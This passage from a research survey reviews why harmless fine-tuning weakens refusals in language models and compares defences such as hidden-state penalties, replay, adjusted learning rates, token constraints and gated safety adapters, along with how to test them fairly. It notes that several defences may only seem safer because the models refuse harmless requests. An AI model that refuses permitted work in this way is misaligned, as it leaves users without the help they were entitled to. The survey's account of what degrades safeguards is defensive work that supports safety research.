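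Hossain and colleagues weight each direction by the average squared projection of the hidden states onto it, so the largest weights go to the directions in which hidden states are largest. These weights also differ from Fisher information in the usual sense, which measures how strongly a small change affects a model's output probabilities and requires gradients to calculate. Quemy found that in GPT-2 small, the directions in which hidden states are largest can matter little to the output.

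The penalty's strength is meant to rise when the task and safety gradients conflict, but smoothing in the formula limits each adjustment to at most 2.5%. Training on 2,000 examples for three passes in batches of 32 takes about 188 updates, and the strength is adjusted every 20 updates. It starts at 0.1 and can therefore end only between 0.08 and 0.125, which is close to a fixed penalty.

The main behavioural test has just 20 harmful prompts, and a keyword search decides whether each response is a refusal.

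| Model | Refusals before fine-tuning | Refusals, no penalty | Refusals, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| LlamaGuard | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| WildGuard | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

Granite Guardian's change is too large to be chance, even with 20 prompts, though a broken training run could explain its collapse. Its recovery to refusing 15 of the 20 prompts is consistent with a true refusal rate from about 51% to 91%. The gains for the other two models could be chance.

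LlamaGuard's results show that the keyword test works poorly for these models. Before any fine-tuning, the test counted one refusal and classed 90% of the responses as ambiguous. After harmless fine-tuning, it rated the model as safer. LlamaGuard is a classifier that normally answers with a label such as "unsafe", which a search for refusal phrases would probably miss.

A second test of WildGuard, on four public benchmarks with LlamaGuard as the judge, provides stronger evidence. Attack success rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning but was 3.6% with the penalty. Hossain and colleagues do not state how many prompts they used, but their percentages fit 36, 67 and 14 successes out of 392. A difference of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. The penalised model also did best on all four benchmarks.

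But these tests contain only harmful prompts. A guard model that rejected everything would get a perfect score, so the results don't show whether WildGuard still lets harmless requests through. The paper also reports no scores for the new task, although its aim is to let developers specialise guard models safely. It doesn't compare FW-SSR with a version that weights all directions equally, either.

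### Reasoning data and the Safety-Direction Penalty

Training a model to write out long chains of reasoning can also weaken its refusals. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 harmless examples of reasoning about mathematics, code and other subjects. They define the safety direction differently from Du and colleagues. They pair each of 520 harmful requests with a refusal and a compliant answer, then subtract the average hidden state for compliance from the average for refusal. Because both averages use the same requests, the direction reflects the response and not the topic.

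The penalty is the squared displacement along this direction, averaged over the layers where CKA shows that fine-tuning changed the hidden states of harmful prompts more than those of harmless ones.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, penalising layers 15 to 19 was enough to protect safety. In the 3-billion-parameter model, penalising layers 20 to 26 reduced displacement in those layers to almost nothing, but safety did not recover because later layers were still displaced. The penalty worked only after Zhu and colleagues extended it to layers 19 to 32. Evidently, a penalty can nearly eliminate displacement in the layers it covers and still fail to protect refusals.

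| Test | 3B, original | 3B, no penalty | 3B, penalty | 7B, original | 7B, no penalty | 7B, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled (HEx-PHI) | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Safety knowledge (SafetyBench) | 69.1% | 57.9% | 69.6% | 79.5% | 76.5% | 79.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.7% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 33.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 4.2% | 5.8% | 3.8% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 15.0% |
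| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 0.4% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 10.4% | 7.5% | 9.6% |

Safety returned to about its original level in both models. The HEx-PHI result may slightly overstate the recovery, since the researchers also used those prompts to choose the layers, but the SafetyBench results are consistent with it.

The reasoning results are less reassuring. On GPQA, both penalised models scored below their original and unpenalised versions, and the smaller model ended close to the 25% expected from guessing. Each gap could be noise, because GPQA has only 448 questions, and the AIME tests have only 30 problems each. Ordinary fine-tuning had brought little clear improvement in reasoning, so there was little gain for the penalty to preserve. Zhu and colleagues also found that the penalty made long chains of reasoning less common in the 7-billion-parameter model, so some of the regained safety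 may have come from learning less of the new style.

Zhu and colleagues set out to fix a pattern in which models lose safety but keep their reasoning ability. They did not find this pattern in Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B or the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, or in a run with a different mathematics dataset. The penalty is untested in those settings.

After fine-tuning, their linear probe could still tell harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy, but their probe for whether the model would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives a similar account of the damage. It converts the hidden states at each layer into token scores to see at which layer the model begins to favour refusing or complying. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the refusal signal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal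 rose earlier and higher. The largest safety-specific weight changes were in the last layers.

If this account is right, preserving the refusal signal is not enough, because later layers must also keep acting on it. That would explain why the penalty failed in the 3-billion-parameter model until it covered later layers, and why ProCon worked better when applied to all layers than to only one.

### The reversion direction

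Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, derive a direction from the model's training history instead of from harmful and harmless prompts. They suggest that safety training moves a model only a short way from the state it reached through much longer earlier training, and that further fine-tuning tends to pull it back. Their reversion direction points towards that earlier state.

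The hidden states drifted along the reversion direction almost at once. The cosine between the drift and this direction was 0.43 after one update and 0.65 by step 20. When Poppi and Lukas blocked movement along it, the final cosine was −0.21 and harmfulness was 8.5% instead of 19.0%, with little loss in task performance.

Poppi and Lukas compared the cosines with those expected for directions chosen uniformly at random, and all 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile. This is a low bar because the 99th percentile is only about 0.04 in 4,096 dimensions, and two unrelated changes to a model can easily exceed it when a few directions account for most of the variance. The blocking experiment is more convincing, though blocking a different high-variance direction would be a useful control. They do not claim that their direction is the only one that matters for safety.

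### Curved paths through weight space

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that fine-tuning updates do not stay orthogonal to the few directions on which safety depends. This challenges a common defence of fine-tuning, which is that updates for an unrelated task will be nearly orthogonal to those directions, or that developers can make them so. Their theory concerns directions in weight space, not in hidden states.

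The argument has three conditions. Safety must depend sharply on a small set of weight directions, the first fine-tuning step must be nearly orthogonal to them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must bend later steps towards them. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H its matrix of second derivatives, the weights after a short time t have moved by

−t·g + (t²/2)·H·g

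The first term can be orthogonal to the safety directions while the second is not. Movement into those directions then grows with t², and the damage grows with the square of that movement, or t⁴.

A model with two weights, x and y, shows the effect. The weight x helps with the new task, and safety depends on y, with damage y²/2. The fine-tuning loss is −x − xy, and both weights start at 0. At first only x affects the loss, so training changes only x. Once x is positive, raising y also lowers the loss. Early in training, x is about t and y is about t²/2 after time t. The damage is then about t⁴/8, so training for twice as long does about sixteen times the damage.

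The objection is strongest against methods that remove the unsafe part of an update once and then assume the remaining path is safe. Springer and colleagues note that projections could avoid the problem if developers kept updating them. A penalty that compares the current model with the original at every step also responds to drift from any cause. In the example, adding 5y² to the loss reduces y at t = 1 from 0.54 to 0.09. But this doesn't hold y at zero, and the penalties described here all keep using directions measured before training, which may become less relevant as the model changes.

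ProCon's warm-up partly tests whether curvature undoes the protection, because ten passes without any penalty follow it. If curvature undid the protection quickly, keeping a light penalty during those passes should have helped a lot. Doing so lowered attack success from 20.5% to about 17% in Llama 2, but made no consistent difference in Llama 3 or Qwen2. Attack success in all three models still ended well above its original level, so some continued drift is possible.

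The experiments by Springer and colleagues support only part of the theory. They calculated the sensitivity of the weights from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated. If each answer contributed one gradient, at most 100 directions could have appeared, so a small number was partly guaranteed. Calculating the curvature term takes too much computation for a large model, so they instead measured how much the finished update overlapped with the sensitive directions. That score generally separated harmful from harmless datasets under full fine-tuning, but it can't be used to tell whether curvature caused the overlap. Under LoRA, which Du, Hossain and Zhu and their colleagues all used, the score did not clearly track harmfulness.

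*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* gives some independent support from experiments that fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and then resumed training on pretraining data. The curvature term contributed more to the loss of what the model had learned when the proportion of fine-tuning data had been higher. These experiments did not involve refusals. Curvature might also be useful for repair. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* uses second-order optimisation after fine-tuning to make harmful answers less likely, on the view that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour without erasing it.

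### Whether safety directions can be isolated

Another objection is that there is no separate set of safety directions to protect. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* examines whether safety behaviour is concentrated in particular linear subspaces and whether it can be separated from general learning, and concludes that the subspaces are not distinct. Earlier defences derived such subspaces from the weight changes made by alignment or safety training. Much of what those changes contain may also be useful for other tasks, in which case protecting the subspace would restrict ordinary learning too.

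Results from the penalties partly fit this. The four directions that RefusalGuard protects account for most of the length of the hidden states, and stronger versions of the penalty lowered utility. Zhu and colleagues found that a direction separating correct from incorrect reasoning pointed slightly away from their safety direction, with an average cosine of about −0.13 after correcting for unequal variance. This overlap is small, since the two directions share less than 2% of their squared length.

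A penalty can be useful without perfectly separating safety from other abilities, as long as the safety it preserves outweighs any loss of those abilities. ProCon's task results suggest this is possible. Evidence that safety subspaces overlap with other abilities is compatible with the refusal-direction experiments, because a single direction can cause refusals without encoding all of the model's information about harm.

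Methods also differ in what they count as a safety direction. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues) defines an alignment direction as the difference in weights between a safe and an unsafe version of a model, and finds that moving the weights orthogonally to this direction rapidly harms safety. The usual advice is instead to keep updates orthogonal to safety directions. The two are compatible because the direction in which safety training moved a model need not be the one in which small changes do the most damage. A developer who protected the wrong kind of direction could make the model less safe.

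### General benchmarks and trained tasks

Most of these studies tested each model only on the task it had just learned, so they cannot show whether the penalties preserve general ability. The table covers fine-tuning on harmless data.

| Study | Trained task | Ability before fine-tuning | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Reasoning or GSM8K | Reported | None |
| Asif and Amiri | GSM8K, MedQA or OpenOrca | Not reported | None |
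| Hossain and colleagues | Not tested | Not reported | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | Reasoning, through GPQA and AIME | Reported | Only those reasoning tests |

Zhu and colleagues come closest, since they test on GPQA and AIME, which are public benchmarks rather than held-out training data. But both benchmarks test the kind of reasoning the training was meant to improve, and the GPQA scores fell under the penalty. None of the four studies reports MMLU or BBH scores, or how often the penalised models refused harmless requests.

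Asif and Amiri ran broader tests after training on ten harmful examples. Llama-3.1-8B with RefusalGuard scored 67.0% on GSM8K, 76.0% on OpenOrca and 64.0% on ARC, a reasoning benchmark. These scores were 6.5 to 9 points below those of the LoRA version. The models had not trained on any of these tasks, so a failure to learn them cannot explain the gap. The gap suggests that protecting refusal directions can reduce general ability, but the size of any loss is unknown without scores for the original model.

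## Simpler alternatives and how preservation is tested

Several methods limit the damage from fine-tuning without constraining the geometry of hidden states. Some train again on old text or take smaller training steps. Others keep a few output probabilities from changing, or weaken the effect of safety training when a prompt looks harmless. A geometric penalty is worth its added complexity only if it preserves general capabilities better than these methods do. Direct comparisons are rare, and test settings vary so much that results from separate papers are hard to combine.

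### Replaying old text

Replay mixes text like that from earlier training into fine-tuning. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, give this text its own term in the loss:

total loss = loss on new data + λ · loss on replay text

The experiments used two versions of the replay loss. One is ordinary next-token prediction, which trains the model on the old text again. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and current models' token probabilities. It penalises changed predictions, so the hidden states can change freely as long as the predictions on the replay text stay the same.

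Most developers keep their pretraining data private, so Marek and colleagues had the model generate a substitute. They prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the marker that begins a text, and it produced passages that resembled pretraining data, including an essay on Cinderella and the start of a Python program. They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting on MMLU and two other question-answering tests.

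The KL penalty prevented almost all the forgetting, whether the replay text came from the model itself or from another model's public training data. Next-token prediction on the public data caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because it trained the model to imitate an unfamiliar source. These results appear only in plots, so the exact size of the benefit is unclear.

*GeRe* found that a hidden-state penalty preserved MMLU scores better than an output penalty whose strength was not tuned. The KL result on Verilog suggests that output penalties can work much better than they did in *GeRe*, although the models and tasks differ.

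Replay can't preserve everything in a model with no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained two 6-million-parameter models, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and then fine-tuned both on Spanish. The model trained on fewer tokens learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The model trained on more tokens could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Geometric penalties presumably face the same limit.

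None of these experiments tested refusals. Text that resembles web pages and code contains few harmful requests, so training a model to match its old predictions on such text may not preserve refusals unless developers add harmful requests to the replay set. Liu, Chen and colleagues' refresh stage is a related remedy, but they applied it after the damage had occurred and used general instructions.

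### Smaller learning rates

In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the forgetting in earlier studies came from large learning rates. They fine-tuned three models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, on a set of medical calculations called MedCalc, using two learning rates. The table shows results averaged across the three models. The general score is the average score on tests of instruction following, school mathematics and programming.

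| Method | MedCalc, rate 0.000001 | General, rate 0.000001 | MedCalc, rate 0.000005 | General, rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 53.4% | 69.2% | 55.8% | 38.1% |
| Penalty on weight changes | 50.6% | 69.7% | 55.5% | 39.5% |
| TALR | 50.1% | 71.7% | 54.2% | 50.2% |
| LoRA | 18.1% | 49.0% | 26.6% | 48.3% |

With plain fine-tuning, the model scored 2.4 points lower on the medical task at the lower learning rate than at the higher one, but 31 points higher on general ability. At the higher rate, penalising weight changes improved general ability by only 1.5 points over plain fine-tuning, while TALR, the team's own method, improved it by 12. TALR reduces the weight of tokens the model gives low probability by multiplying each token's loss by p^(1/τ), where p is that probability and τ controls how sharply the weight falls as p decreases.

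Researchers who test a penalty only at a high learning rate could therefore credit it with preventing damage that a lower rate would have avoided. Lin and colleagues note, however, that lowering the rate doesn't always eliminate this damage, and sometimes makes the model learn the new task less well.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, found a much higher price for small rates. Their method, FINCH, adjusts the rate during training:

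learning rate = κ / √(current training loss)

The constant κ sets the overall scale. When the loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles. The formula comes from an upper limit on how much one training step can raise the loss on old tasks. The main term of that limit is the learning rate times the square root of the current loss, and FINCH holds this product constant. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but the experiments used the AdamW optimiser, so the support for FINCH is mainly experimental.

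In one test, Prashant and colleagues taught two models facts about fictional authors. The general columns show the average percentage-point change on four benchmarks, including MMLU.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, general | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
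| Small fixed rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| TALR | 62.5% | −2.5 | 63.3% | −4.8 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

FINCH matched plain fine-tuning on the new facts and avoided most of the forgetting. Across three tasks and both models, it reduced the total drop in general benchmark scores by 93%, although gains on some tests can offset losses on others in this figure.

The type of data may explain why a small fixed learning rate did well in one study and poorly in the other. Models already predict most words in a worked medical calculation, but they can't predict the biography of an invented author, and TALR gives little weight to such unpredictable words. The length of training may matter too. Marek and colleagues found that halving a low learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same result, so a small rate can look ineffective when training stops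 too early.

FINCH might also preserve refusals, because it takes its smallest steps early in training, when Du and colleagues saw the refusal direction turn fastest. Prashant and colleagues did not test refusals, but they found that FINCH cut the drop on TruthfulQA from 13.9 points to 2.6.

### Constraining a few tokens

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose PACT, which penalises changes in the probabilities of a small set of "safety tokens". To find these tokens, they have a chat model answer harmful questions, then run its pretrained base model over the same answers. For each token in the vocabulary, they subtract the base model's probability from the chat model's at every position and average the differences. The tokens with the largest averages include "I", "cannot" and "provide", but also a comma and "or".

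Raising the scores of the top 50 tokens cut attack success on Qwen2.5-7B from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of 50 random tokens resulted in 35%. But making "I" and "cannot" more likely at every step could push a model to refuse almost anything, and this test used only harmful prompts, so it could not detect refusals of harmless ones. Blocking the top 50 tokens raised attack success only to 41.5%, so the model's safety did not depend entirely on them.

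During fine-tuning, PACT penalises the KL divergence between the original chat model's and the current model's probabilities for the safety tokens, with more weight on the tokens that differed most. It barely constrains the rest of the vocabulary. Harmful training answers can weaken the original model's tendency to refuse, so PACT also uses that model's predictions with the prompt removed.

The formula may fail to penalise a fall in the safety tokens' total probability. For the original model, it rescales these tokens' probabilities so that they add up to 1. If it does the same for the current model, the penalty depends only on the tokens' relative shares. If the probabilities of "I" and "cannot" then fell from 60% and 30% to 0.6% and 0.3%, the penalty would not change, even though the model had almost stopped using either word.

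Wang and colleagues tested four models with up to 10% harmful training data. They report attack success rates of 6% to 9% on StrongREJECT and 14% to 30% on HarmBench, with task accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Their headline results do not cover general benchmarks or false refusals.

### Switching safety training on by prompt

*CLEAR* (2026) addresses a different problem, the loss of general ability when developers add safety training. It freezes the original model and trains a LoRA adapter on safe answers to harmful prompts. A small network called a gate reads the prompt's hidden states at three layers and produces a number g between 0 and 1, which scales the adapter's effect:

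output = (W + g · ΔW) · input

The gate learns from labelled harmful and harmless prompts, with extra weight on deceptive ones. The method uses hidden states to assess whether a prompt is harmful, but does not penalise their geometry. The table gives medians of three runs.

| Model and method | HarmBench attacks | Safe XSTest questions refused | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
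| Llama-3-8B, full fine-tuning | 2.0% | 10.8% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, LoRA always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, CLEAR | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% | 63.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 9.5% | 4.8% | 46.5% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, full fine-tuning | 0.0% | 5.2% | 38.1% | 55.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, LoRA always on | 1.0% | 4.4% | 38.2% | 54.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, CLEAR | 0.0% | 9.6% | 41.6% | 55.4% |

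On Llama, CLEAR stopped nearly all the attacks and scored 7.1 points higher on GSM8K than full fine-tuning, but its MMLU score was the lowest of the four, three points below the original model's. The model is identical to the original when g is 0, so this drop means the gate was partly open on ordinary exam questions. On Gemma, CLEAR refused twice as many safe questions as the original model did.

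The gate may also contribute less than the design suggests. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, average gate scores for harmful and harmless prompts differed by only 0.09, yet attack success fell from 22.5% to 0.25% and the GSM8K score did not fall. *CLEAR* reports no results for an always-on adapter on the Qwen models, so it's unclear whether those models needed a gate.

Simple replay might have prevented some of the loss on Llama. All the methods trained on WildJailbreak, whereas mixing safety examples into general data barely lowered the Tülu 3 model's GSM8K score.

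### Different settings, different verdicts

Researchers often test safety-preserving methods under different conditions. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, compare the published set-ups of two well-known methods, SaLoRA and SafeLoRA. The set-ups differ in the layers trained, the LoRA rank, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the harmful questions and the model that judges the answers.

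Training settings vary just as much in newer papers. *CSULoRA* (2026) trains adapters on the attention layers for three passes at a learning rate of 0.00005. *Safety Anchor* (2026) trains adapters on all linear layers for 20 passes at a learning rate of 0.00001.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested ordinary LoRA and SafeLoRA under the same settings. SafeLoRA uses the weight difference between a chat model and its base model as a guide to safety. After training, it projects any update that departs too far from this difference back towards it. They used four models, four tasks with checkable answers, two ranks and two choices of layers, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the training data.

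At each method's most accurate checkpoint, SafeLoRA gave fewer harmful answers in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and task, but was also less accurate in 11. The results depended heavily on the model. On GSM8K, SafeLoRA raised Qwen-4B's accuracy from 72.8% to 79.1% and slightly reduced harmful answers. On science questions, it made Qwen-8B less accurate and raised its share of harmful answers from 5.7% to 9.7%.

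Plain fine-tuning often caused little safety loss, so there was little to prevent. The rate of harmful answers generally rose in the first one or two passes through the training data and then fell, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended close to their starting rates. A study that stops after one pass could therefore find a safety loss that a longer run would not. *CSULoRA* reports that harmless data did not consistently weaken safety, so its tests add unsafe examples to the training data.

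The choice of test could reverse the conclusion about safety. After training on GSM8K, Llama-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more on a set of clearly malicious prompts from BeaverTails. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge, Llama Guard, rated many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. This probably inflated Qwen-4B's 48.7% harmfulness rate after such training, so a method that only kept the model writing sentences would have appeared to improve safety.

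### Defences under one recipe

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) built a library that reimplements many published defences and tests them with the same training recipe and judges. They fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data, giving 16 combinations, and averaged refusal rates over seven sets of harmful prompts.

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 combinations, but by very different amounts. Code data lowered them by 64.5 points in Llama-3.2-3B and by 0.3 in Qwen3-4B. Mathematics data lowered them by at most 5.6 points, so a defence tested only on mathematics would have had little decline to prevent.

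Seven training-time defences, including the weight-space method AsFT, barely improved on plain fine-tuning and did not transfer across model families, with refusal rates of 22% or less. SafeGrad, which changes the gradients during training, did far better. After fine-tuning on legal data, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate was 93.6% with SafeGrad and 51.9% without it, compared with 80.3% originally. A model can exceed its original rate by becoming more cautious in general, and the main comparisons do not include how often the SafeGrad-trained model refused harmless prompts.

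These results come from one random seed and one set of training settings, so some of the weak defences might do better if tuned individually. Tuning made a large difference in the library's medical example. Task Arithmetic, a repair that adds a multiple of the weight change from safety training, raised refusals on HarmBench from 57.5% to 72% at a strength of 0.2. At full strength, it cut refusals to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%.

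SafeTune shows that reported gains often fail to carry over to new conditions. Its published list of representative methods does not include VCL, ProCon or RefusalGuard, so it doesn't show whether the gains from those three penalties would carry over.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would include scores for the original model and for a copy fine-tuned without a defence. VCL's benchmark table omitted the original model's scores. Seth and colleagues also train defended and undefended models for the same number of steps, so that a defence can't look better just because its model trained for less time.

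Models being compared should also have learned the new task equally well. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) warns against interpreting a small loss of old abilities without also considering the gain on the new task. In several experiments, Marek and colleagues match models on the new task by training each one until it reaches the same loss on the new data.

Each method needs its own tuned learning rate. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) uses the same learning rate and adapts the same layers for six methods, which removes some accidental differences between them. But a shared rate can favour one method over another, as LoRA's poor medical scores in Lin and colleagues' study suggest. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning disappeared on one type of model once the researchers tuned both rates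 in the same way.

Running every method with several random seeds would show which differences are larger than chance. *When to Adapt* (2026) is one of the few studies to include low learning rates among its baselines. But on its smaller model, it runs its own method and LoRA with three seeds and the other baselines with one.

Safety tests need harmful prompts from several sources and harmless prompts that resemble them. One of the medical models in SafeTune refused 79.5% of harmful prompts on HarmBench but 22.1% on AdvBench, so a single benchmark can mislead. Researchers should also check that answers make sense before counting them as safe or unsafe.

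Testing preservation also requires general benchmarks on which scores can drop measurably. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a suitable setting, in which fine-tuning cut general scores by 33.2 points on average. One model improved from 40.6% to 65.0% in mathematics but stopped following instructions on how to format its answers.

The table shows how far four comparisons meet these conditions.

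| Comparison | Original model scored | Equal gains on the trained task | Harmless lookalikes | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prashant and colleagues (FINCH) | Yes | Nearly, for FINCH and plain fine-tuning | No | Four |
| *CLEAR* | Yes | Nearly, by attack success | Yes | GSM8K, MMLU, TruthfulQA |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Yes | No | No | None |
| Seth and colleagues | Yes, for refusals | No | Not in the main comparisons | Instruction following and text prediction |

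None of the four includes a penalty on the spectrum of hidden states or reports how that spectrum changed, though *CLEAR* comes closest. SafeTune has a monitor for representation collapse based on spectral entropy, which is closely related to effective rank, so its users could add this measurement fairly easily.

Researchers could test whether a geometric penalty adds anything by training four versions of a model: one with plain fine-tuning at its best learning rate, and three that add replay, the penalty, or both. They would measure effective rank, the share of variance in the top directions, and the separation of harmful from harmless prompts in each version. If the version with both preserved general capabilities no better than the version with replay alone, developers who can use replay would have no reason to add the penalty. If it preserved them better, researchers could use the measurements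 to check whether the hidden states had changed in the way the penalty is meant to change them.
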